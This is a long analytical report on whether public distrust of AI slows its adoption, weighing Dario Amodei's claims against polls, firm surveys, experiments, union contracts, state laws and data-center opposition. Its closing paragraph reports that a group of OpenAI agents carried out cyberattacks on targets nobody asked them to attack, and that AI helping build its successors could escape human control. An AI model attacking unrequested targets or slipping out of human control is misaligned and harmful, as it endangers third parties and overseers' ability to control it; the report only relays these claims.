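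Baker's best evidence is Gallup's polling on jobs. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years rose from 73 percent in 2025 to 79 percent in 2026, and from 62 to 75 percent among those under 30. Amodei's forecast was about this younger group's jobs, and the rise followed it. But they were also the people applying for entry-level jobs that year, so they may have drawn their conclusions from the job market. Pew found that job loss was already among the main reasons for concern about AI in 2021, four years before the forecast.

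### Are missing benefits the cause?

If Amodei is right, people who have gained from AI should trust it more, but personal gains don't seem to have created much public goodwill toward it. In Pew's February survey, 30 percent of adults said that chatbots helped their productivity and 5 percent said that chatbots hurt it. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so that 30 percent is roughly three in five users. Yet 40 percent of adults expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, and 16 percent expected it to have a positive effect.

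Amodei could fairly answer that he meant curing diseases, not writing emails faster. That makes his explanation hard to test, because nobody can yet compare people's trust before and after such a cure. But his explanation is hard to reconcile with the differences between countries. AI hasn't cured cancer in China either, and 87 percent of Edelman's respondents there trusted it. Undelivered promises can't explain why trust is higher there unless people in China have already felt more of the benefits or never heard the promises.

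He may also be wrong that most people find the promises deceptive. In *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*, Weimer (2026) reviewed polls in which a majority agreed that AI would open new possibilities and alleviate suffering, while three-quarters thought it incapable of making ethical decisions. Two-thirds of Navigator Research's respondents found medical advances from AI appealing, though people can find a benefit appealing without expecting to get it.

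People may believe in AI's benefits but expect others to receive them. Edelman's *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026) surveyed 33,938 people in 28 countries in late 2025. Among low-income respondents, 54 percent expected AI to leave them behind, compared with 31 percent of high-income respondents, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In Britain and the United States, the low-income figure was above 65 percent. If this expectation explains the distrust, a medical breakthrough would build trust mainly if people thought they could afford it.

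### Does the distrust predate AI?

The best evidence that distrust of AI reflects an older, more general distrust comes from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Its *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that people who trust public institutions more also tend to be more optimistic about governments using AI. The link is weaker between countries, so general distrust explains disagreements about AI within a country better than differences between countries. The OECD's question was also about AI in public services, which differs from trusting a company like Anthropic.

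Americans' trust in AI regulation also seems to depend partly on which party holds the White House. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By 2026, under Trump, the figures were 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats. Over the same period, lack of confidence in AI companies fell from 60 to 53 percent among Republicans and rose from 59 to 65 percent among Democrats, while the national figure stayed at 59 percent.

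Supporters of both parties use the same chatbots and hear many of the same warnings, so the chatbots and warnings probably don't explain why their views moved in opposite directions. Feelings about who holds power are a better explanation. This supports Amodei's claim that attitudes to institutions shape attitudes to AI, but not his claim that the distrust is decades old, since the Democrats' figure for government rose 20 points in about two years.

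Americans are not unusually wary in general. Seven in ten are reluctant to trust people with different values, backgrounds or sources of information, which Edelman (2026) describes as in line with the global average. Yet their trust in AI was the lowest of the five countries in Edelman's October poll. That low trust seems to have a cause more specific to AI, although wariness of people who are different is not the same as distrust of institutions.

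### Errors, misuse and jobs

Experience of AI's mistakes could easily explain why people only sometimes trust its answers. But it is a poor explanation for the recent fall in trust in businesses, because people's opinions of AI's ability have been improving.

Misuse of AI is a more plausible cause of distrust. In the TechRadar opinion article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI*, Benedict Collins argues that the public's suspicion is justified. He writes that police officers have used a network of AI-powered license-plate cameras to stalk former partners, and that automated systems have sent traffic fines to the wrong drivers, who then had to prove their innocence. Such cases are good reasons to distrust AI, but we can't tell from them how many people distrust it as a result. In Pew's February survey, though, 71 percent of respondents expected AI to make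 their personal information less secure.

Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* blames the backlash on AI's harms to other people, which are growing faster than the industry can address them. Job loss is the harm Americans most agree on. In June, 71 percent told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, and only 5 percent expected more. Marco Marabelli, a professor at Bentley University, which runs the business survey with Gallup, thinks students and young professionals fear companies will use AI instead of people. He adds that they care more than older people about the electricity and water data centers use.

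Job fears explain the age pattern better than the other accounts. Undelivered cures and decades of corporate misconduct affect everyone, but people under 30 are the ones trying to start careers. The weakness of this explanation is that fear of losing work is mostly a prediction, which some people will have based on seeing friends fail to find jobs and others on reading Amodei's forecast.

### Could any data settle the argument?

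Most of these polls sample different people each time and don't record which warnings respondents have heard. Researchers could survey the same people before and after a major warning and compare those who noticed it with those who didn't.

An experiment would be better still. Researchers could randomly assign people to read Amodei's forecast about jobs, his hopes for curing disease, or an article about something else, and then ask how far they trust the tools, the companies and the government. If Baker is right, the people who read the forecast should trust the industry least. Amodei's account implies that neither the forecast nor the promise of cures would change trust much. But the experiment would measure only the effect of a single reading, and Baker's complaint is about years of headlines.

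Amodei's proposed remedy is harder to test because it requires an actual medical cure. Researchers would then have to compare whether patients who benefited came to trust AI companies more than similar patients who did not. The existing polls count against Baker's claim that warnings are a major cause of the hostility, at least outside the question of jobs, but they don't show that Amodei's remedy would work.

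## Is distrust what slows AI's spread through workplaces?

Distrust seems to do little to keep AI out of workplaces, but it limits how much work people hand over to it. Nearly half of American workers use generative AI, even though most Americans say they don't trust AI. These workers use it for only a small part of the working week, however, and surveys of firms and programmers suggest that people check most of what it produces.

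### How far AI has spread at work

In May 2026, 45.2 percent of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for their jobs, up from 40.7 percent six months earlier, according to the national Real-Time Population Survey (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). But AI took up only 6.3 percent of all work hours. If users work about as long as everyone else, that is 14 percent of a user's work time, or five and a half hours in a 40-hour week.

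Gallup's February survey of 23,717 employees also found that many used AI but few used it daily. Half used it at least a few times a year, 28 percent a few times a week or more, and 13 percent daily, according to *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (WICPA, 2026), a summary from a Wisconsin accountants' association. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users later told Gallup they spent less time searching and writing. Most noticed no change in how much they collaborated or how hard they had to think.

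Far fewer firms than workers report using AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of firms at 17 to 20 percent from December 2025 to early May 2026. The news site TechInformed described a government working paper that put it at just over 21 percent in the second quarter.

In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, written for the Federal Reserve, Allen (2026) explained why estimates of AI adoption differ. In late 2025, 18 percent of firms and 41 percent of workers used AI, but a survey of executives implied that 78 percent of the workforce worked for an employer that used it. The main reason is firm size. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of American firms but employ only 27 percent of workers. Firms with 250 or more make up less than 1 percent but employ 56 percent, and they are the most likely to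 use AI.

Suppose an economy has 95 firms with 10 workers each and five firms with 1,000 each, and that ten of the small firms and four of the large ones use AI. Then 14 percent of firms use AI, but those firms employ 69 percent of workers. If half the workers at those firms use AI, then 34 percent of all workers use it.

Measured AI adoption also depends on how surveys word their questions. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which a manufacturer could take to exclude a chatbot in the sales office. When the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, the share of manufacturers reporting it rose by 159 percent.

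The American figures shrink quickly as the measure moves from access to heavy use:

| Measure | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce employed by firms that use any AI, November 2025 | Allen | 78% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs, May 2026 | Nordqvist | 45% |
| Employees who use AI daily, February 2026 | WICPA, on Gallup's survey | 13% |
| Work hours that involve generative AI, May 2026 | Nordqvist | 6% |

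Firms' own use of AI is also limited. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57 percent of American firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Only about 10 percent of the firms surveyed responded, so the figures could be off if AI users were more or less willing to reply than other firms.

Britain shows the same pattern. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that among firms with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from about 12 percent in September 2023 to 35 percent in June 2026. Only a tenth of the firms using it in 2026 said they used it extensively. Among employees, 55 percent used AI for work or education.

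AI companies also publish figures from their own records. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts samples of conversations with Claude by task. The September 2025 edition found that when firms built Claude into their own software, 77 percent of their use involved handing tasks over to the model rather than working through them with it. In the Claude app, the figure was about half. The firms' figure shows heavier reliance than the surveys suggest, but these firms are among Anthropic's most enthusiastic customers, and software that calls a model automatically allows little back-and-forth.

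Even so, generative AI has reached workers much faster than the computer did. Alan Krueger reported in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1993) that about 25 percent of American workers used a computer at work in 1984 and 37 percent in 1989. The share reached about 46 percent in 1993, twelve years after IBM launched its personal computer. Generative AI reached 45 percent three and a half years after ChatGPT launched. The figures are fairly comparable because the Real-Time Population Survey's question was modeled on the government's earlier one about computers.

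Those researchers, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, also compared AI with the internet in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). Within two years of ChatGPT's release, about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI at home or at work, compared with 20 percent for the internet two years after it opened to commercial traffic.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, objected to comparing AI adoption with personal computer adoption in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that personal computers were expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot for free, and that counting users ignores how many hours they spend with the technology. Both objections are fair, but the ease of trying a chatbot also helps explain why distrust has been a weak barrier to first use.

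### What firms say holds them back

Firms that don't use AI mostly say they have no use for it. Smith reports in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* that 63 percent of the state's businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months said it didn't apply to what they do. About 22 percent cited privacy or security, and 7 percent cited cost. The state's results are close to the national ones.

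Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, asked 3,500 firms a similar question in early 2025. In its *AI Adoption Research* (2026), 71 percent said they had not identified a use for AI, 60 percent lacked the skills and 22 percent had ethical concerns. The ministry stressed that ethical concerns were the most significant barrier, because 80 percent of the firms that had them rated them as significant. That works out to about 18 percent of all firms, compared with 44 percent that had not identified a use for AI and considered this a significant barrier.

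The ministry also interviewed 100 of these firms at length. Most had some doubts about AI but said the doubts had not stopped or delayed their use of it. Firms that didn't use AI were more distrustful, often because they didn't understand how it would work in their business. In such cases a demonstration might help more than reassurance.

Distrust looks more important in European data. Among European Union firms that had considered AI and decided against it, 70 percent cited a lack of expertise, 54 percent unclear legal consequences and 53 percent data protection and privacy, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an analysis of official 2025 data by Bulgaria's chamber of commerce (BCCI). The share citing privacy had risen from 49 percent the year before.

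Much of the contrast comes from which firms answered. The European question covers firms that had seriously considered using AI, and roughly half of them had worries that involve trust in a supplier or in the law. It leaves out the many firms that never saw a use for AI. Distrust therefore seems to matter most after a firm has found a use for it.

These reasons are also self-reported, and firms may be wrong about their own motives. A manager who thinks chatbots are unreliable might answer that AI doesn't apply to the business. Another might cite privacy because it sounds better than admitting to never having looked into AI.

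*Artificial Intelligence* (Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey, 2026) covers 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. It tests whether fewer firms used AI in industries where more firms reported a given obstacle, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and between industries. Legal, ethical, privacy and security concerns were associated with lower adoption, but that link weakened over the period, while the links with lack of skills, unsuitable data and poor fit grew stronger.

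More firms were citing privacy by 2025, but such concerns had become worse predictors of which industries stayed away from AI. The study can't establish causation. The three economists acknowledge that an industry may discover it lacks the skills only after it starts using AI heavily.

In the last quarter of 2025, over 20 percent of American firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026, TechInformed reported. If lawyers or wary staff had been blocking many of the projects that managers planned, adoption should have fallen short of the forecast. This is only weak evidence, however, because managers may already have allowed for those delays in their forecasts.

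### Do countries that trust AI use it more?

Among the United States, Britain and Germany, workers use AI most in the country where people trust it least, the opposite of what we would expect if distrust were the main obstacle. In Edelman's October 2025 poll, Americans trusted AI slightly less than Britons did, and Britons slightly less than Germans. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in seven countries early in 2026 and found that 43 percent of Americans and 36 percent of Britons used generative AI for their jobs, with a lower share in Germany.

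The most distrustful of the three countries is also ahead in adopting AI, so distrust seems unlikely to slow adoption much. But a comparison of three countries with fairly similar levels of trust can't establish that distrust has no effect, let alone that it encourages people to use AI.

A comparison across countries fits Amodei's claim better. Microsoft's AI diffusion report for the second half of 2025 estimated that 28 percent of working-age Americans used AI, which ranked the United States 24th in the world. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore led, both with over 60 percent. These figures count any use, including at home. Both leaders are small, rich countries with good internet connections and governments that promote AI heavily. Their people may also trust AI more, but the ranking can't separate the effect of trust from these other influences.

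Bick and colleagues tried to separate some of the factors behind the gap in AI use between American and European workers. In the six European countries, 32 percent of workers used AI, 11 points below the American figure. The researchers estimated that 55 percent of the gap, or about six points, comes from differences in age, education, occupation, industry and firm size, with a larger share of Americans working in the jobs and firms where AI is most common.

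When they also accounted for whether employers encouraged staff to use AI, nearly the whole gap disappeared. Encouragement could reflect trust, since a manager who thinks AI is unreliable won't urge people to use it. But a manager may also encourage staff because AI suits their work, in which case usefulness explains both the encouragement and the use. Firms with better personnel management also used AI more, and good management has no obvious connection with trust in AI.

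Europe's lag in adopting technology also began long before chatbots. Demirer (2026) pointed out in *Discussion of "Mind the Gap"* that American shops adopted scanners and barcodes four to six years before European shops did. Barcodes raised few of the worries that people have about AI, so whatever delayed them in Europe could be delaying AI there too.

### What experiments show about reliance

Experiments can test whether people act on the trust or distrust they express in surveys. The best known is reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), in which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business-school applicants would do as students. Participants could earn money for accuracy, and had to choose whether to bet on their own forecasts or a statistical model's.

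Some participants first saw how the model performed. It was better than the humans but still made mistakes, and these participants were much less likely than the others to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes. This suggests that a firm that tries AI and sees it make a mistake could drop it too soon.

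Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They asked people to estimate things like a man's weight from a photograph, then let them revise their answers after seeing advice. Everyone got the same advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an algorithm and others it came from people. Participants moved further toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals, who forecast for a living, gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary people did and were less accurate as a result.

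The two results fit together fairly well. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and many of Dietvorst's had. People may start with plenty of confidence in a machine and lose it quickly once they see it err. If so, distrust would do more to stop people from expanding their use of AI than from trying it.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and his colleagues also found that people were far more willing to use an imperfect model when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Most office uses of AI already allow this, because a worker can edit a draft before sending it. Workers have less chance to make such adjustments with agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves.

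Both pairs of experiments used simple statistical forecasts, and participants had little to lose. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel ran a much larger test inside a business, randomly assigning 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to be interviewed by a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Professional recruiters predicted that the AI interviews would work less well, but applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 percent more job offers. When applicants could choose, 78 percent picked the AI.

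The recruiters were more skeptical than the results justified, and the applicants were not put off. The firm could also try the system without trusting it much, because a person still read each interview and decided whom to hire.

Trusting AI too much is also a danger. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem that OpenAI's GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. The consultants knew the subject and could have rejected the model's advice, so being able to check AI's work doesn't guarantee that people will do it properly.

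### Using a tool without trusting it

Programmers are the clearest case of people using a tool they distrust. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys them every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of respondents using AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43 to 33 percent, according to Tech.co's *Survey*, and the share who distrusted it rose from 31 to 46 percent, according to Tech Brew (2025).

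The programmers' main complaint, shared by two-thirds of them, was that AI answers were "almost right, but not quite" (ADTmag, 2026), and 45 percent said that fixing AI-written code took more time. Their distrust came from using the tool, and it did not make them stop using it.

The 2026 edition seems at first to reverse the trend. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that 87 percent of respondents had some trust in AI's output and calls this a huge increase from 31 percent a year earlier. But the site had changed the possible answers:

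| How far programmers trust AI output, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48% |
| For low-risk work only | 16% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |
| Not for most work | 12% |

A programmer who checks every line could have answered "distrust" in 2025 and "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their mind, so the two years' answers are not comparable. Most of that 87 percent is trust that depends on checking, which isn't really trust by the definition used earlier.

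The same people use AI heavily. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73 percent of those who use AI coding assistants do so every day. About a third of daily AI users spend at least four hours a day using it. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that the share using AI agents daily at work rose from 14 percent in 2025 to 37 percent in April 2026, and that people mostly monitor what the agents do.

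Programmers are choosier about where they use AI. When they develop software with it, 67 percent have it write code in areas they know well, but only 20 percent use it to release, run or repair the live systems that customers depend on. They can easily spot a mistake in familiar code, whereas one in a live system can take a website down. The difference is what one would expect if distrust limited how deeply people use AI but had little effect on whether they use it, though employers' rules or AI's weaker performance on live systems could also explain it.

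An important weakness of these surveys is that respondents volunteer, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's own site, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Different people also answer each year. If skeptics started using AI because their employers told them to, average trust among users would fall even if no one had become more distrustful.

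Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, draws a conclusion closer to Amodei's. In an interview with McKinsey, *Building trust to scale AI*, he said that "adoption has moved faster than confidence" and that the gap affects how quickly AI can scale. He has a stake in this because his company sells verified technical information as a way to make AI more trustworthy. But his claim is more careful than saying AI can spread only as fast as trust, since he accepts that it has already spread faster.

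Workers in other occupations also use AI in ways their opinions of it wouldn't predict. In the 47-country survey by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, fewer than half of respondents were willing to trust AI. Yet 66 percent of employees who used it at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56 percent had made mistakes in their work because of it. People under time pressure may skip checking even when they believe it is needed.

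Some workers use AI without their employer's approval, a practice known as shadow AI. Microsoft and LinkedIn's *Work Trend Index* (2024) found that 78 percent of AI users brought their own tools to work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* points out that some use must begin with employees, because in the Census data workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, while only 18 percent of firms used it in a business function. Allen doubts that shadow AI still explains much of the gap between worker and firm surveys, because so many executives now say their firms have adopted AI.

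A cautious employer evidently can't keep AI out altogether. But an employee with a private chatbot account can't connect the chatbot to the payroll system or let it answer customers by itself. Those uses need the employer's approval, so distrust can still slow the kinds of AI that would change the most jobs.

### Amodei, Patel and the case against diffusion

Two months before the FT lunch, Amodei explained what slows AI without appealing to trust. In a February 2026 podcast interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked him why such capable models had not changed the economy more. Amodei described two "fast exponentials", meaning quantities that keep multiplying. The first is the models' capability, and the second is their diffusion through the economy, which follows the first. He expected AI to spread "much faster than any previous technology", but not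 instantly.

Amodei's example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A single developer can install it and start work at once. A large company must first put it through legal, security and compliance reviews. Its leaders have to decide whether the tool is worth, say, $50 million, persuade the managers below them, and roll it out to perhaps 3,000 developers. The company may also have to change security permissions or rewrite old software. As a result, Amodei said, start-ups adopt a new product many months before "a large enterprise that does food sales".

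Dwarkesh Patel, the host, replied that diffusion is "cope", a comforting excuse for what the models can't do. Companies hire people all the time and pay them over $50 trillion a year worldwide, even though hiring is slow and risky. An AI should be much easier to take on, because it can read a company's messages and files in minutes, and once one copy works well, the company can use as many identical copies as it likes. If companies still prefer to hire people, Patel reasoned, the AI must be unable to do the job.

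Patel had tried using language models to pick the best clips from his interviews, and they did "a seven-out-of-ten job". A human editor might start at that level too but would learn his tastes over the following months. The models didn't learn them, so he kept hiring people.

Patel's comparison with hiring leaves out the contracts, references, trial periods and long history of court cases that help employers deal with bad hires. Employers have much less to rely on with AI. One architecture practice told the British ministry's researchers that it didn't know who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building's design. A firm in that position could reasonably prefer a human architect to an equally good AI.

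Amodei's example explains less than he suggests. Start-ups and food distributors can buy the same Claude Code, so the tool's abilities can't explain why one buys it months before the other, but review and rollout can. Patel, however, was asking why AI does so little of the work even where people have adopted it enthusiastically, and differences in when firms buy it don't explain that.

Amodei conceded part of the point. He said that models needed to become more reliable at operating a computer, and that this was "actually blocking deployment". He recalled that their scores on a standard test of that skill had risen from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in a year and a quarter. He also agreed that AI had not yet reached what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He thought that even after it does, the resulting revenue might take a year or two to arrive, or conceivably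 five.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor put much more weight on institutions. They argue that a new method has to become a usable product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations then have to reorganize around it. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign the building and the work, not just replace the steam engine with a motor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, however quickly the models improve.

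They expect progress to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a tool that many American hospitals bought to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in the developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Hospitals that remember this will rightly be slow to buy the next tool.

The evidence so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor better on how much workers use AI than on how many use it. AI has reached 45 percent of American workers in a few years, which is quick by historical standards. But their essay cited an estimate that generative AI accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of work hours in 2024, and by May 2026 the figure was only 6.3 percent. That is a large proportional increase from a very low base, so it is consistent with either a slow or a fast transformation.

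### Which brakes are trust under another name?

One way to sort these obstacles is to ask which would still slow AI's spread if everyone involved completely trusted the tool and its maker.

| Brake | With complete trust |
|---|---|
| Legal and compliance review | Much shorter, though firms would still have to follow the law |
| Security review | Shorter, but outsiders could still attack the system |
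| Checking of output | Would mostly stop |
| Budget approval | Remains, because even a reliable tool may not be worth its price |
| Training and staff rollout | Remains |
| Old software and working habits | Remains |
| No identified use | Mostly remains |
| Missing capability | Remains, and the trust would be a mistake |

Legal and security reviews are largely organized distrust. A company pays lawyers and engineers to assume that a vendor may lose its data or that a model may behave in unintended ways, even if nobody there is personally suspicious. Amodei may have had some of the same obstacles in mind when he listed these reviews in February and when he spoke of trust in April.

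But the reasons firms give most often for not using AI, that they have no use for it and lack the skills, would remain even with complete trust. So would much of what Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A factory owner in 1900 could have trusted electric motors completely and still needed years to rebuild the factory.

Missing capability is easy to confuse with distrust, because both lead a manager to say that AI isn't good enough yet. If a model really does get four documents in ten wrong, the manager is right, and a better model, rather than a better reputation, will solve the problem. Experiments by Dietvorst and his colleagues suggest that some managers will still avoid AI after it has improved, and only that remaining reluctance is due to distrust.

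Competition pushes firms to adopt AI despite all of these obstacles. In the British interviews, many firms that used AI said they had adopted it mainly to stay competitive. One called it "imperative to survival", and another said that everyone seemed to be using it. In the ministry's larger survey, only 12 percent gave competition as a reason, while 65 percent wanted to be more efficient. The interviews may have drawn out a motive that firms don't think of first, or the most anxious firms may have been more willing to talk.

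Fear of falling behind can make a firm buy AI that it doesn't trust, but so far that fear hasn't made many firms stop checking the AI's work. Among the British firms using AI, 67 percent reported significant human input or checking and only 2 percent reported none. That could change if the tools become reliable enough. In the earlier example of the firm that needs documents, once the real error rate falls to 2 percent, a firm that keeps paying the checker has to compete with rivals whose costs are less than half its own.

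## Can public distrust slow AI through laws, unions and local opposition?

People who distrust AI may use it at work and still oppose it as voters, union members or neighbors. They have kept AI out of some jobs and stopped some data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, but they have not visibly slowed its spread through the American economy as a whole. Office workers, whose jobs Amodei has warned about most, have gained very little protection from these efforts.

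Limits on AI can slow its deployment by restricting where people may use existing models, as when a state bars chatbots from giving therapy. They can also slow its development, for instance by requiring a company to wait before it trains a more capable model. Unions and state legislatures have mostly tried to limit deployment, whereas Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown was about development.

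### Union contracts

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. It wanted the studios to bar AI from writing or rewriting scripts and to keep writers' work out of AI training. The studios at first offered only yearly meetings about technology.

Under the final agreement, text produced by AI does not count as a writer's work or as source material. Studios pay less for a rewrite than for an original script, so without this rule a studio could have generated a rough draft and paid a writer the lower fee to fix it. The agreement also stops studios from forcing writers to use AI and requires them to disclose any AI-generated text they give writers. Writers may still use AI if the studio consents. The guild did not win the ban on training it sought, but it reserved the right to challenge the practice.

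The contract therefore removed much of the profit in replacing a writer with AI, but did not ban its use. If Griliches was right that profit drives adoption, this should discourage studios from using AI for scripts. But the effect is hard to measure, because nobody publishes reliable figures on how many scripts are written with the help of AI.

Later contracts have also set conditions on AI without banning it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA ended a strike against video game companies in 2025, after nearly eleven months. The companies must now get performers' consent before using digital replicas of their voices or likenesses, and performers can suspend that consent during a strike. In February 2026, nurses at the Montefiore and Mount Sinai hospitals in New York ended a strike of about a month with contracts that included safeguards on AI. Las Vegas hotel workers had won severance pay in 2023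 of $2,000 per year of service for anyone who loses a job to technology, so replacing someone after ten years would cost the hotel an extra $20,000.

Dockworkers have won the strictest terms. Their union on the East and Gulf coasts, the International Longshoremen's Association, shut the ports there for three days in October 2024. The union wanted to keep out even partly automated cranes. The contract its members ratified in February 2025 runs until 2030 and keeps an existing ban on fully automated terminals. Employers can introduce partly automated equipment only after agreeing with the union on staffing.

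A comparison with the West Coast suggests that such terms slow automation. The dockworkers' union there accepted automation in 2008, and Los Angeles and Long Beach now have several highly automated terminals, while the East Coast has some partly automated ones. But Los Angeles and Long Beach handle enormous amounts of cargo, which makes expensive equipment easier to justify, so union rules may explain only part of the difference. Most of this equipment also predates current AI.

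Dockworkers have unusual power because a few terminals handle so much trade that a strike does immediate damage. Few office workers have that much leverage. Only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and the share is even lower in finance, which employs many junior office workers.

Even workers with strong legal rights may struggle to control software that anyone can open in a browser. In Germany, elected works councils have a say over technology that employers could use to monitor staff. In January 2024 a works council asked a Hamburg court to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT. The court refused because the employees used their own accounts and the company could not see how they used them.

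### Laws about particular jobs

In August 2025, Illinois passed one of the clearest bans on AI in an occupation. The law prohibits anyone from offering therapy in the state through AI and prohibits licensed therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions. Therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, with the patient's consent, for notes from recorded sessions. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

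The law removed some products from the market. Ash, a chatbot app designed for therapy, stopped serving people in Illinois and urged them to complain to their legislators. But the law covers services that offer therapy, so Illinois residents can still discuss depression with a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. The ban therefore probably reduced the use of therapy apps more than it reduced the number of people seeking comfort from AI. Some of them may have switched to general chatbots, which were not designed for therapy.

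Illinois also passed a law in 2025 requiring community college courses to have a qualified human instructor, who may use AI in teaching. A California law that took effect in January 2025 lets health insurers use AI to review claims, but a licensed professional must decide that a treatment is not medically necessary before an insurer can refuse it on those grounds. As in the earlier example, where a legislature requires a firm to keep its $25 checker, the California law allows AI but preserves some human work.

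The effect is stronger in driving. In February 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a proposal to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature. Driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco and other cities. Snow might have delayed them in New York anyway, but the law stopped companies from trying.

Legislators have had less success with rules that cover many occupations at once. California's legislature passed a "No Robo Bosses" bill in 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, calling its restrictions too broad. In November 2025, U.S. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley proposed requiring large companies to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs caused by AI. These reports would improve the statistics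 and might embarrass some employers, but they would not prevent any layoffs.

Amodei has proposed measures that would go further. IThome's *Anthropic CEO Amodei: AI may cause large-scale, long-term job losses* (2026), a Chinese summary of his June 2026 policy essay, lists retraining grants and tax breaks for companies that keep their staff. Such a tax break could slow job losses without slowing AI adoption, because a firm could collect it while giving AI to every employee.

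In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei doubts that legislators can keep up with AI. He compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. He warns that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to matching a country of geniuses in the years Congress can take to pass a law. States move faster, as Illinois showed, but each can protect only its own residents.

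### Opposition to data centers

Local opposition has stopped more AI construction than national politics has. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion worth of American data center projects that opponents helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Only $18 billion of that was blocked outright. In the following three months, it counted another $98 billion in blocked or delayed projects.

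These totals are large partly because they count delayed projects at their full announced value, the same as cancelled ones. The news site Heatmap counted only cancellations and found at least 25 that followed local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024. That was roughly 3 percent of the around 770 planned data centers it was tracking, though the cancellations may also have discouraged other developers from applying.

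A developer that loses a site may also build the data center elsewhere. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for Project Blue, a huge development that residents feared would strain the desert city's water and electricity supplies. The developer switched to a design that uses much less water and pursued the project outside the city limits. In December, state regulators approved an agreement to supply it with power. Residents had changed the design and delayed the project somewhat, but had not stopped it.

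Most residents who fight data centers object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise or the loss of farmland. Many would fight a warehouse on the same site, so only part of this opposition reflects distrust of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders connected opposition to data centers with distrust of AI in December 2025, when he called for a national moratorium on new data centers so that democracy could catch up with the technology.

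A shortage of data centers could slow AI development and deployment, since companies need them to train new models and run existing ones. But refusing a data center would do little to protect local jobs. An accounting firm in Tucson can use a model running in Virginia, so local workers may face the same competition from AI wherever the computers are.

### Amodei's call to slow development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei wrote that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". One reason he gave was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which could put progress beyond human control. The other was that a large group of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks that summer on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

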